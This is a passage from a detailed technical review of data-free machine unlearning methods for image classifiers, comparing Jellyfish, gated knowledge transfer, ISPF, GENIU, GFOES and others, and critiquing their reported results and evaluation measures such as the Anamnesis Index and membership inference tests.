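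Jellyfish had higher accuracy on the retained data than every baseline except retraining in four of the six settings. SCRUB did better when removing one class from CIFAR-10, and plain gradient ascent did best when removing two classes from MNIST. These are good results for a method that works without the real data, but the baselines use different losses, so the comparison is not a second test of noise against real images.

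With 20 CIFAR-100 classes removed, Jellyfish's accuracy on the retained data was 58.79 per cent, against 78.13 for the retrained model, although Wang and colleagues describe this as comparable to retraining. The confusion loss may cause the gap, because its formula, as printed, can choose a runner-up class that is also being forgotten. If a request covers both leopards and tigers, this loss can train the model to label leopards as tigers while the hard loss trains it to stop recognising tigers.

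The baselines may also be weak. After fine-tuning on the retained CIFAR-10 photographs, the model's accuracy on the retained classes was 68.11 per cent when one class was missing and 86.55 per cent when two were. Further training on real photographs should not lower accuracy by 22 points in one case and less than four in the other, which suggests that the learning rate was unsuitable.

### The CIFAR-100 starting model

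The original CIFAR-100 model's retained accuracy of 64.43 per cent makes those two rows hard to interpret. Retraining with 99 classes instead of 100 supposedly raised retained accuracy by 16 points, to 80.71 per cent, though the task was only slightly easier. Retraining with 80 classes, which should be easier still, gave a lower score.

The original and retrained models scored almost the same on the retained training images, 99.11 and 99.10 per cent, so insufficient training does not explain why the original did much worse on new images. That could happen if the two training runs treated the images differently, for example if only one of them used random crops and flips.

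After Jellyfish removed one class, its retained accuracy was 78.45 per cent, 14 points above the original model's. The update used noise made from the original model and a penalty for moving away from that model's weights, neither of which could improve accuracy on real photographs that much. CONFUSE's retained accuracy rose by about the same amount, while none of the other unlearning methods gained more than a point. Perhaps Jellyfish and CONFUSE started from a better model than the one in the "Original" column.

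How serious the 20-class result is depends on the starting accuracy. Jellyfish lost under six points if it started at 64.43 per cent, but about 20 if it started near 80. Accuracy on the retained training images fell from 99.09 to 76.58 per cent, which supports the larger estimate.

### Repair with noise for the retained classes

Jellyfish's optional repair stage uses error-minimising noise as a stand-in for the classes to keep, rather than for the forgotten data. Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with one client whose accuracy had fallen noticeably. On that client's local test set, the model scored 93.90 per cent before unlearning, 85.41 after unlearning and 91.88 after repair, so repair recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. A retrained model scored 92.26.

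Chundawat and colleagues found the opposite with Min-Max in 2022, when repair without real data did not help. Neither paper investigates the difference, so any explanation is a guess, but the amount of damage before repair probably contributed. Jellyfish's repair began with a model that was still right 85 per cent of the time, whereas Min-Max often left a model with accuracy close to chance. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, noise failed to teach a new network to recognise photographs, but such noise may still be good enough to correct a small error in a working one.

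The type of damage may matter too. If the confusion loss has raised the "dog" score for every image, the model will mistake some horses and deer for dogs. Training on noise from all nine retained classes could rebalance the constants in the last layer, and again the noise would not need to resemble photographs. Min-Max probably did more harm in the earlier layers, where rebalancing would not help. It had also already trained on retained-class noise during the impair step, so there was less to gain from more training on similar noise.

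The evidence for repair is thin. Wang and colleagues report results for only one client, chosen because its accuracy had dropped. They don't give the size of its test set or the accuracy on the forgotten class after repair. Since repair partly reverses the effects of unlearning, it could bring back some of what the model was supposed to forget.

### Missing baselines and independent tests

The main results include no other strictly zero-shot method. Wang and colleagues credit Chundawat and colleagues' paper as an inspiration for the noise, but they test neither Min-Max nor gated knowledge transfer. Min-Max would have been easy to beat, given its earlier results. Gated knowledge transfer would have been a stronger baseline. In Chundawat and colleagues' tests, it removed one CIFAR-10 class from AllCNN completely and reduced retained accuracy only from 84.05 to 81.97 per cent. This drop is smaller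 than Jellyfish's on ResNet32, although gated knowledge transfer lost 28 points on ResNet9.

Wang and colleagues also do not report how many clients took part or how they divided the data among the clients. In the pseudocode, the number of noise updates depends on how many pictures a client holds, so a good result with one large client might not hold for many small ones.

The tables give single figures with no measure of spread. The main results include forget accuracies of 4.94 and 7.57 per cent for one class. These must be averages or mistakes, because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so accuracy on one class can only be a multiple of 0.1 per cent. Lanyon et al. (2025) show that testing unlearning methods on a model from a single training run gives unrepresentative results. Repeating only the unlearning with new seeds does not solve the problem. A convincing comparison of noise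 and photographs would therefore need several independently trained original models.

No one appears to have independently replicated Jellyfish, although Wang and colleagues link to their code. Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Image Feature Fusion-based Federated Client Unlearning (FCU)*, praise it for preserving accuracy but call the disentangling stage computationally intensive. They give no measurements and do not include Jellyfish in their experiments, which remove one client's medical images while every class remains.

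Wang and colleagues' own timings suggest that the computation Jellyfish requires is a minor objection. It took 67 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 115 for QuickDrop and 2,379 for retraining. But it used more graphics memory than either on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it used 4.45 gigabytes, compared with 0.95 for retraining.

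## Do other synthetic stand-ins work better?

Gated knowledge transfer, which Chundawat and colleagues preferred to Min-Max, trains a new network to copy the original classifier's predictions for every class except the forgotten one. Later researchers changed how the synthetic inputs are made, and several of their methods allow some real data.

### Copying everything except one class

The original classifier acts as a teacher. The student has the same architecture but starts from random weights. A third network, the generator, turns random numbers into images and trains to find images on which the other two disagree as much as possible:

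$$D_{KL}\big(T(\tilde{x})\,\|\,S(\tilde{x})\big) = \sum_k T_k(\tilde{x}) \log \frac{T_k(\tilde{x})}{S_k(\tilde{x})}$$

$T_k$ and $S_k$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class $k$. The student trains to reduce the same quantity, plus an extra term that makes its intermediate layers respond like the teacher's. The student takes ten steps for every generator step. The generator therefore keeps producing inputs that the student can still learn from, whereas a Min-Max or Jellyfish client finishes generating its noise before the update begins.

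A filter sits between the generator and the student. An image passes only if

$$T_i(\tilde{x}) < \epsilon \quad \text{for every forgotten class } i$$

Chundawat and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01, so the student is trained only on images to which the teacher assigns a "cat" probability below 1 per cent. An untrained ten-class network would assign each class a probability of about 10 per cent. When they raised the threshold to that level, the generator eventually produced no more images below it, and training stalled after about 1,750 epochs.

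When the AllCNN student had to forget aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, it scored 81.97 per cent on the retained classes, compared with 85.72 for a retrained model. Chundawat and colleagues also removed each of the other classes in turn, and the average gap to retraining was 5.2 points. The gap was 0.09 points for deer but more than 10 for cats and for dogs. They attribute this to features that the classes share. The filter may be a more specific cause. It probably rejects many dog-like images because their "cat" probability is above 1 per cent, so a student that must not learn about cats also trains on few dog-like images.

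Training also has to stop at the right time. Once the student's outputs match the teacher's on the retained classes, the two differ mainly on the forgotten class, so the generator concentrates on it. With AllCNN on MNIST, the student began to recognise the forgotten digit after about 250 epochs. The filter can't fully prevent this, presumably because an image with a "cat" probability of 0.9 per cent still passes, and the student can learn a little about cats from it.

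Chundawat and colleagues report accuracies for the best student from before that point, which they chose by testing on real images. For an owner without data, they suggest testing on synthetic images made with Yin and colleagues' feature-matching method. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, accuracy on these images began to rise at nearly the same time as accuracy on real ones, so the stopping problem looks solvable without real data.

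The method is also slow. Song and colleagues found that it took 14,761 seconds to unlearn one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, while retraining took 10,816. At that speed, it makes sense only for a model owner who cannot retrain.

### When the filter rejects too much

*Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the filter and the generator work against each other. The student never learns the forgotten class, so its probability for that class stays close to zero. Suppose the forgotten class is "cat", and the teacher gives an image a "cat" probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The "cat" term adds $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.001) \approx 6.1$ to the disagreement. If the teacher gives another image a "dog" probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the "dog" term adds only about 0.5. The generator therefore does best by producing cat images,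 which the filter discards.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect while removing the digit 7 from an SVHN classifier. When they copied the whole classifier without a filter, 10 per cent of the generated images were 7s. With the filter, 45 per cent were 7s, and the filter rejected 78 per cent of all images. So the filter rejected a third of the generator's output even though the teacher classified those images as other digits.

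Their method, ISPF, makes two changes. The first reverses the sign of the forgotten-class term in the loss that the generator minimises:

$$-\sum_{k \in \text{retained}} T_k \log\frac{T_k}{S_k} \;+\; \sum_{f \in \text{forgotten}} T_f \log\frac{T_f}{S_f}$$

The generator still looks for disagreement about dogs and trucks, but it now avoids images that the teacher considers cats.

The second change replaces the filter by training the student on every image with edited teacher scores. ISPF lowers the forgotten class's score to the lowest score in the list and shares the difference equally among the retained classes. If cat is the forgotten class and the teacher's scores are 8 for cat, 5 for dog and −1 for truck, the cat score drops to −1, and the 9 points removed raise dog to 9.5 and truck to 3.5. The student then learns from cat-like images which other class a cat most resembles, and a retrained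 model also has to classify cats by that resemblance.

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for AllCNN on CIFAR-10. They removed each class in turn and averaged the results. Every row except those for the original and retrained models is for a student model trained without real images.

| Method | Retained accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.91 | 90.91 |
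| Retrained model | 91.39 | 0 |
| Copying with no unlearning | 84.85 | 84.85 |
| Rejecting only images classified as the forgotten class | 85.08 | 65.67 |
| Gated knowledge transfer | 57.62 | 0 |
| New generator loss, old filter | 84.93 | 0 |
| Edited scores, old generator loss | 76.76 | 0 |
| ISPF (both changes) | 86.02 | 0 |

ISPF does slightly better than copying with no unlearning, so forgetting the class barely hurts performance. It scores five points below retraining because it learns from synthetic images.

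The student in the fourth row never trained on an image that the teacher classified as the forgotten class, yet it recognised 65.67 per cent of real photographs of that class. It must have learned the class from the smaller probabilities in the teacher's outputs for other images. Any stand-in for the retained classes can leak the forgotten class in this way if the update copies all the teacher's probabilities.

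Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, which sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and rescales the others. With the old generator loss and AllCNN, retained accuracy on SVHN was 86.58 per cent with this edit and 91.15 per cent with the one they propose. They suggest that the zero distorts what the student learns about the retained classes. But both edits leave the ratios between the retained classes' probabilities unchanged, because the proposed edit adds a constant to every retained score, which multiplies all those probabilities by the same factor, as rescaling does.

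The generator is a more likely cause. A target of exactly zero keeps lowering the student's "cat" probability, which increases the generator's reward for producing cats. The new generator loss removes that reward. With this loss, the two edits were within 0.1 points of each other in three of four tests.

The 57.62 per cent for gated knowledge transfer is far below the average of about 80 per cent that Chundawat and colleagues reported for the same network and dataset. Zhang and colleagues used a different generator method and trained the student for 10,000 steps instead of up to 40,000. When they switched to the original paper's generator method in an appendix, gated knowledge transfer scored 20.49 per cent with AllCNN on SVHN, where Chundawat and colleagues had reported 92.43. Given such a large gap, Zhang and colleagues' runs were probably too short for the older method. The runs are good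 evidence that ISPF learns faster, but weaker evidence that it ends up more accurate.

Gated knowledge transfer has done badly on residual networks in several groups' tests. It lost 28 points with ResNet9. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues measured 55.23 per cent retained accuracy and Zhang and colleagues measured 58.11 per cent, compared with 83.33 per cent for ISPF.

### Making the stand-ins during training

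A generator that learns from a finished classifier also learns its biases. *GENIU* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, studies training sets in which one class has ten times as many images as each of the others and the owner has to remove that class. With this imbalance, stand-ins for the small classes can pick up features of the large one. For example, in an MNIST model trained mostly on 9s, the stand-in for 3 looked more like a 9.

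GENIU avoids this by preparing the stand-ins while the real images are still available. As the classifier trains, the owner optimises one piece of error-minimising noise per class, using the same kind of loss as a Jellyfish client. A generator learns to turn each piece of noise into a real photograph from its class. The owner can then delete the training set and keep only the noise and the generator, which together take up 6.1 megabytes for CIFAR-10 instead of 169. The noise selects the class, and the generator supplies the features that noise usually lacks.

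For each class, GENIU picks the photograph the classifier is least certain about. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because confidently classified stand-ins cause a slow start.

To unlearn, the owner trains on a single batch with one generated image per class. The loss is

$$\sum_{k \in \text{retained}} L_k + \sum_{f \in \text{forgotten}} \frac{1}{L_f}$$

where $L_k$ is the cross-entropy loss on the image for class $k$. The gradient of $1/L_f$ is the ordinary ascent gradient multiplied by $1/L_f^2$. That factor is 400 when the loss is 0.05, but only about 0.05 when the loss has reached 4.6. The push is therefore strong at first and then fades, unlike the combined forgetting loss in Jellyfish, which keeps pushing at full strength.

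On the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, GENIU reduced AllCNN's accuracy on the large class from 94.52 to 1.03 per cent. Accuracy on the retained data fell from 59.52 to 49.48 per cent, while a retrained model reached 63.47. The update took 0.16 seconds. In an ablation, when Zhang and colleagues ran the same update with stand-ins made after training, retained accuracy was 41.6 per cent instead of 77.1.

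That ablation doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance, because GENIU's generator learned from real photographs and the later stand-ins did not. The comparison with gated knowledge transfer doesn't isolate it either. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, that method's retained accuracy stayed between 22 and 27 per cent at every level of imbalance tested, so something else must have caused most of the failure. The paper also describes the method's inputs as Min-Max noise, so it is unclear what the experimenters ran. UNSIR, which uses real retained images, beat GENIU when the small classes had at least a fifth as many images as the large one.

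The larger drawback is that the owner has to plan for unlearning before training starts, so GENIU cannot help with an existing model whose training data is gone. The stored generator also raises a privacy problem, because it has learned to reproduce a photograph from every class. In a face-recognition model, that would include a photograph of the person who later asks to be forgotten. The owner would have to remove that person from the generator too, which makes GENIU more useful for saving storage than for meeting deletion requests.

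### Moving away from the real data

Error-minimising noise is meant to imitate a class as the classifier represents it. Song and colleagues argue that once the forget set is gone, the owner has only the class's name, which contains no information about what its pictures look like. Their method, GFOES, therefore generates images that are deliberately unlike the class, labels them with its name, such as "cat", and trains the classifier on them. The classifier learns to associate "cat" with irrelevant features, which disrupts what it had learned about cats.

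This is the reasoning behind UNSIR's error-maximising noise, but GFOES adds a check on side effects. It needs some real photographs of the retained classes for this. The generator minimises

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{L_{\max}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\min}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the original classifier's loss on the generated images when they are labelled "cat", and it should be high. To get $L_{\min}$, the method runs a trial update on the generated images and the real photographs, then measures the updated classifier's loss on the photographs. The generator therefore learns to produce images that do little damage when the classifier trains on them. The method adjusts the weight $\lambda$ automatically during training.

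The unlearning has two phases. The first trains on the generated images and the real photographs at a high learning rate, and the second trains on only the photographs at a tenth of that rate.

Song and colleagues compared methods under the same limits on data. The table covers ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one class removed. Each cell gives retained accuracy, then forget accuracy, in per cent. The original model scored 90.23 and 85.82.

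| Method | 5% of retained photographs | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFOES | 86.35 / 0 | 87.93 / 0 | 88.97 / 0 |
| UNSIR | 84.00 / 0 | 84.19 / 0 | 86.94 / 0 |
| Gradient ascent on random noise | 59.12 / 32.14 | 63.04 / 23.91 | 64.99 / 11.23 |
| Training from scratch on those photographs | 47.21 / 0 | 58.43 / 0 | 69.38 / 0 |

GFOES keeps two to four points more accuracy than UNSIR, but takes 620 seconds instead of 27. Nearly all of that time goes into training the generator.

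The third row is close to the random-pixel control that the *Jellyfish* paper lacks. After gradient ascent on random noise, the model still partly recognised the forgotten class and was much worse at recognising the others. This suggests that optimising the noise helps, though random noise might have given a different result with Jellyfish's extra losses and limits on weight changes. However, the forget accuracies for gradient ascent on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 are identical to two decimal places in all six settings, so at least one of those rows was probably copied by mistake.

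An owner without photographs has more than the word "cat" to work from, because the trained weights contain a lot of information about cats. The argument for moving away from the data does not account for this information. Gated knowledge transfer uses the weights alone to recover much of what a classifier has learned about its retained classes. Imitating the missing data is therefore difficult but possible.

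Like UNSIR's noise, the GFOES images can't cause forgetting through the last layer, so it has to come from changes in earlier layers or from the real photographs. Song and colleagues' ablation shows that both the generated images and the photographs matter. With 10 per cent of the retained photographs and the same two learning rates, the photographs alone reduced forget accuracy to 11.30 per cent and left retained accuracy at 77.16. With only generated images in the first phase, forget accuracy was zero and retained accuracy was 60.81. Using both kept forget accuracy at zero and gave a retained accuracy of 87.54.

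Jellyfish raises the loss on inputs that the classifier classifies as cats, while GFOES lowers it on inputs that the classifier gives almost no probability of being cats. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same network with the same data, so the evidence doesn't yet favour either approach.

### Replacing only the retained data

Some methods keep the real forget set and synthesise the retained data. The zero-shot version of *Representation Unlearning* uses the most minimal stand-in, with no images for the retained classes. It leaves the trained network unchanged and inserts a small network, $f_\phi$, just before the last layer to alter an image's features.

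Training $f_\phi$ has two goals. Features of retained classes should pass through unchanged. Without retained images, the method uses the last layer's weight vector $w_c$ as the typical features of class $c$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N_r}\sum_{c} N_r^c\,\|w_c - f_\phi(w_c)\|^2$$

where $N_r^c$ is the number of retained training images in class $c$ and $N_r$ is their total. The owner therefore needs a record of the class sizes. The second goal uses real images from the forget set and moves their features towards the average of all the weight vectors, so that they no longer point to any particular class.

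The paper also tests a version with real retained images, which gives a rare direct measure of how much performance is lost by using a stand-in. Each cell gives retained accuracy, then forget accuracy, in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class photograph collection.

| Network and data | Classes removed | Retrained | Real retained images | Weight vectors instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.1 / 0 | 93.5 / 1.9 | 93.2 / 4.0 |
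| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 74.4 / 1.1 | 73.4 / 0.2 | 69.3 / 0.2 |
| ResNet-34, Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 59.7 / 0 | 58.7 / 0.6 | 51.6 / 0.5 |

The loss in retained accuracy grows from 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 4.1 on CIFAR-100 and 7.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Part of it may come from the design of $f_\phi$, which has a hidden layer only in the zero-shot version. But the pattern fits the earlier result with corrupted weight vectors: a poor stand-in for the retained classes lowers accuracy on those classes, and the method still removes the forgotten one. The result also suggests that success on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of success on harder datasets, a caveat that applies to most of the methods here.

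Chen and colleagues' ZS-PAG uses adversarial examples in place of the same missing data to find directions in which the weights can change without much harm to the other classes.

Domain adaptation adjusts a trained model to a new kind of input, such as drawings instead of photographs. A 2026 method removes unwanted classes during this process by optimising synthetic samples of them. Jellyfish also synthesises the data to be forgotten.

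### How the alternatives compare with Jellyfish

The methods differ so much in the data they need that a single ranking would be misleading.

| Method | What the synthetic data replaces | Real data needed | What the update trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish | The forgotten class, plus retained classes in the optional repair | None for the server's update | The original model |
| Gated knowledge transfer | Retained classes | None | A new network |
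| ISPF | Retained classes, with some images of the forgotten one | None | A new network |
| GENIU | All classes | The full training set, but only during training | The original model |
| GFOES | The forgotten class | 5 to 20 per cent of the retained images | The original model |
| Representation Unlearning, zero-shot version | Retained classes | The forget set and the class sizes | A small added network |
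| ZS-PAG | Retained classes | The forget set | The original model |

Only gated knowledge transfer and ISPF need as little real data as Jellyfish. On CIFAR-10, Jellyfish lost 2.9 points of retained accuracy with ResNet32, while ISPF lost 4.9 with AllCNN and 8.7 with ResNet-18. The networks differ, and Wang and colleagues tuned Jellyfish on this task, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

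Jellyfish can be expected to keep more accuracy, though, because it starts from a classifier that already recognises the retained classes and only has to avoid damaging it. A new student starts untrained and can learn only from the synthetic images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, copying the classifier lowered accuracy by six to nine points, even when nothing was removed.

A student trained from scratch has an advantage in forgetting, because it can learn about cats only through the synthetic images. An edited classifier may still have most of the features it learned from real images.

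## How completely is the class erased?

Zero accuracy on the forgotten class shows only that some other class always scores higher on its images. Lowering the forgotten class's bias term in the last layer can achieve this without changing any features. Suppose the forgotten class is "cat" and, after such a change, cat photographs score 5 for "dog", 4 for "deer" and 4 for "frog", a mixture that dog photographs almost never produce. Anyone with a few cat photographs could train a small classifier to recognise this mixture and so detect cats again.

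A retrained model would also reveal something about cats, because the features it learned from other animals, such as fur, ears and legs, separate cats from trucks and, to some extent, from dogs. A useful test therefore has to measure how much more the unlearned model reveals than the retrained one.

### How fast the model relearns the class

If the cat features survive, a little training should bring the class back quickly. Chundawat and colleagues turned this into a measure called the Anamnesis Index:

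$$\text{AIN} = \frac{r_t(M_u, M_{\text{orig}}, \alpha)}{r_t(M_s, M_{\text{orig}}, \alpha)}$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of training batches a model needs before its accuracy on the forgotten class comes within $\alpha$ per cent of the original model's. The numerator is for the unlearned model $M_u$ and the denominator is for the retrained model $M_s$. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 5 because some unlearned models recovered most of their accuracy in a few steps and then took a very long time to recover the rest.

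Suppose the original model recognised 90 per cent of cats, so the target is about 85 per cent. If the unlearned model reaches it after 12 batches and the retrained model after 60, the index is 0.2. The ideal value is 1. A much lower value suggests that the model still contains information about the class, while a much higher one may mean that unlearning changed the weights so much that the change is noticeable.

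| Network | Data | Classes removed | Index for Min-Max | Index for gated knowledge transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| AllCNN | SVHN | 1 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| AllCNN | SVHN | 2 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| AllCNN | MNIST | 1 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| AllCNN | MNIST | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 24 | 211 |
| LeNet | SVHN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
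| LeNet | MNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet9 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 12 | 212 |
| ResNet9 | SVHN | 1 | 2 | 143 |
| ResNet9 | MNIST | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first row shows that after Min-Max's update had ruined AllCNN, the network relearned the missing class in about a ninth of the time the retrained model needed. So an update on noise can do a lot of damage without erasing much. Min-Max takes only a few training steps, which may explain why the damage was so easy to reverse.

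Gated knowledge transfer did much better, but 0.81 is its best AllCNN result. In two other settings the index was 0.37 and 0.30, although forget accuracy was zero in both. Those students relearned the class in about a third of the time expected of a retrained model.

The values above 100 are harder to interpret. Chundawat and colleagues call them anomalous and say the ratio is very large because the retrained model reached the target in a single epoch. But dividing by one leaves a number unchanged, so if the retrained model did take one epoch, the LeNet student needed 211 to relearn the same class. The training schedule may be the cause, because it cuts the learning rate to a tenth whenever accuracy fails to improve for two epochs. A network that stalls early would then make only tiny updates.

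LeNet also scores a perfect 1 on the index after Min-Max on MNIST, though it still recognised 99.37 per cent of images of the digit it was meant to forget. By the formula, a model already inside the margin needs no training and should score 0. Presumably the experimenters first checked accuracy after one epoch, and the retrained model also needed one epoch. If so, the index can give the same score to a model that forgot nothing and to one that forgot everything.

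The definition also doesn't specify which data the models relearn from, and it measures accuracy only on the forgotten class. If the relearning data were all cats, a model could reach the target accuracy by labelling every image "cat", regardless of its features. Relearning on a mixture of classes would be a stricter test.

### Do the training photographs stand out?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular photograph was in the training set, usually from how confidently the model classifies it. For a forgotten class, the attacker has to tell the deleted training images from new images of the same class. A model retrained without that class was trained on neither, so an attack on it should be right about half the time.

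On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that the attack's success rate on the forgotten data fell from 97.96 per cent before unlearning to 53.28 per cent after Jellyfish, compared with 50.07 per cent for the retrained model. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the rate after Jellyfish was within 0.7 points of the retrained model's.

They conclude that the forgotten data is statistically indistinguishable from unseen data, but they report no significance test and don't say how many images they attacked. If they used 1,000 training and 1,000 test images of the class, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, and 53.28 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance. If they used only 200 images in total, the same result could easily be due to chance.

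They don't describe the attack either, and its reported success before unlearning, 97.96 per cent, is surprisingly high. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) used a much more elaborate attack, with 128 reference models, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It scored 64.17 per cent at telling training images from new ones, measured as the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50. The networks and measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the 97.96 per cent is not a success rate of the usual kind.

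Even a score of exactly 50 per cent would not show that the class had been erased, because the attack only looks for memory of particular photographs. A model would pass if it treated the cat photographs it was trained on like new ones, even if its features separated both perfectly from dogs. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the attack tests untraining, while a request to remove a whole class calls for unlearning.

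Chundawat and colleagues ran a different membership attack on gated knowledge transfer. It uses only the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. A score of 1 means the attack classifies the images as training data.

| Model (AllCNN, CIFAR-10) | Training images | Test images | Retained images | Forgotten images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
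| Retrained | 0.939 | 0.748 | 0.998 | 0.403 |
| Gated knowledge transfer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They read the last row as a failure of the attack, explaining that the generator favours images about which the teacher is very confident, so the student learns to be confident about everything. That reading is fair as far as it goes, since an attack that gives the same answer for every image reveals nothing about any of them. The attack was already weak on the original model, where it classified most test images as training images.

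Chundawat and colleagues say in their abstract that the zero-shot approach offers good protection against membership inference, but a failed attack is no evidence of protection. The row also shows that the retrained model often made low-confidence predictions on forgotten images, whereas the student made high-confidence ones. This difference counts against the method, because Chundawat and colleagues aimed for behaviour similar to the retrained model's.

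### Which class does the model fall back on?

A model that has never seen a car doesn't guess at random when it meets one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles mostly calls them trucks. An unlearned model that calls them something else has not reproduced retraining, even if it never says "automobile". The dissertation turns this into a test called MIA-NN, for membership inference attack via nearest neighbour:

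1. Retrain several models without the forgotten class.
2. For each remaining class, such as "truck", take the model's "truck" score on test images and fit a simple classifier that separates trucks from the other remaining classes by that score alone.
3. Run the forgotten class through it and count how many automobiles it accepts as trucks.
4. Average over the retrained models and choose the class with the highest count as the nearest neighbour.
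5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for that class with the unlearned model's scores, and compare.

The dissertation also applies an existing attack, U-LiRA, which uses a model's predictions on the forgotten class to predict whether the model was unlearned or retrained. The ideal attack accuracy is 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Forget accuracy is averaged over removing each of the ten classes in turn, and the next column is for the automobile class.

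| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Automobiles accepted as trucks (%) | U-LiRA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 89.6 | 50 (ideal) |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0 | 75.7 | 72.57 |
| Random labels | 0 | 34.3 | 96.79 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.12 | 18.1 | 84.47 |
| SVD (suppresses features of the class) | 0 | 50.0 | 79.30 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 8.8 | 71.91 |
| SalUn (changes only the most relevant weights) | 0 | 5.2 | 97.50 |
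| TRW (the dissertation's own method) | 0 | 82.1 | 71.12 |

SalUn's results show how much the usual measures can miss. It classified almost no automobiles as trucks, even though its forget accuracy was zero, its retained accuracy was 92.11 per cent, and it scored 96.33 on an ordinary membership test where the retrained model scores 100.

One explanation is that SalUn's model still uses the boundary between automobiles and trucks, which it could only have learned from automobiles. But training on random labels could also push automobiles away from "truck" without leaving any such knowledge behind. So a low score proves that the model differs from a retrained one, but is only weak evidence that features of the class survive. The two attacks also give different results for SCRUB, which does badly on the first and is among the best on the second. No method gets close to 50 per cent on U-LiRA;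 the best result is 67.72 per cent, from a version of TRW that updates only two layers.

Only the last step of MIA-NN can be done without training data, although Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny says the method needs none. Choosing the neighbour and setting the benchmark both require retrained models, so MIA-NN is more a test for researchers than a threat from outsiders. An outsider could, however, easily guess that the neighbour is "truck".

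TRW fine-tunes the model on real forgotten and retained images, with new target probabilities for the forgotten ones. To set these targets, it removes the forgotten class from the original model's output, multiplies each remaining probability by $e^{\beta s}$, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here $s$ is the similarity between the class and the forgotten one, taken from their weight vectors in the last layer, and $\beta$ is 10. TRW includes the multiplication because retrained models give far more lopsided probabilities than rescaling alone does. Suppose the original model gives an automobile probabilities of 0.90 for "automobile", 0.06 for "truck" and 0.04 for "ship". If "automobile" is forgotten, rescaling alone gives 0.60 for "truck" and 0.40 for "ship". With invented similarities of 0.3 for trucks and 0.1 for ships, the multiplication raises "truck" to 0.92.

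Among the synthetic methods, ISPF's edited scores keep the ratios between the retained classes unchanged, as plain rescaling does, so its students probably fall back on the nearest class less often than a retrained model would. Jellyfish's confusion loss targets the nearest class, but the method identifies that class from noise. Wang and colleagues don't report which classes their model assigns to real photographs of the forgotten class. The dissertation's ten baselines don't include UNSIR, Min-Max, gated knowledge transfer or Jellyfish, so its results provide no direct evidence about noise.

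### How far are the outputs from retraining?

Comparing the models' full outputs avoids having to guess which class to look at. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, removed whole digit classes from a small MNIST network with four methods that combine a loss on real retained images with some form of gradient ascent. All four reached zero forget accuracy, and their average loss on the forgotten images was nearly the same, between 4.37 and 4.40. They then measured the typical difference from the retrained model's scores on those images:

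$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta z\|^2}{c}}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the difference between the two models' lists of scores and $c$ is the number of classes. The result ranged from 0.009 for a method called SimNPO to 0.509 for one called ProjGD, a 58-fold difference between methods that look identical by accuracy and almost identical by loss.

The small figure doesn't show that SimNPO is unusually good at forgetting. The "retrained" model used as the reference starts from the original weights, not from scratch, and takes 500 steps on the retained images. The unlearning methods start from the same weights and take the same number of steps. SimNPO's settings had almost switched off its forgetting term, so it repeated nearly the same calculation as the reference. The experiment still shows that models with zero accuracy and a matching loss can behave very differently.

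Zhao and colleagues also work out the gap exactly for linear regression. The method minimises the loss on the retained data minus $\rho$ times the loss on the forgotten data. At $\rho = 0$ the solution is the retrained model, and any ascent moves past it. For evaluation inputs $X_a$, the gap is

$$\frac{\rho}{n} K_{af}\Big(I - \frac{\rho}{n} K_{ff}\Big)^{-1} e_f, \qquad K_{af} = X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^\top$$

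Here $n$ is the size of the full training set, $X_f$ holds the forgotten inputs and $e_f$ holds the retrained model's errors on them. The matrix $K_{af}$, which they call leverage, is similar to the overlap between noise and photographs. Both multiply two sets of features together, but in $K_{af}$ the factor $H_r^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that the retained data already strongly constrains. $K_{ff}$ is the same quantity computed among the forgotten inputs.

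With a single forgotten example, $K_{ff}$ is a number, and the gap on that example is $s/(1-s)$ times the retrained model's error, where $s = K_{ff}\,\rho/n$. The gap is 0.11 times the error at $s = 0.1$, equal to it at 0.5, and nine times as large at 0.9, so increasing $s$ quickly makes the result less like retraining.

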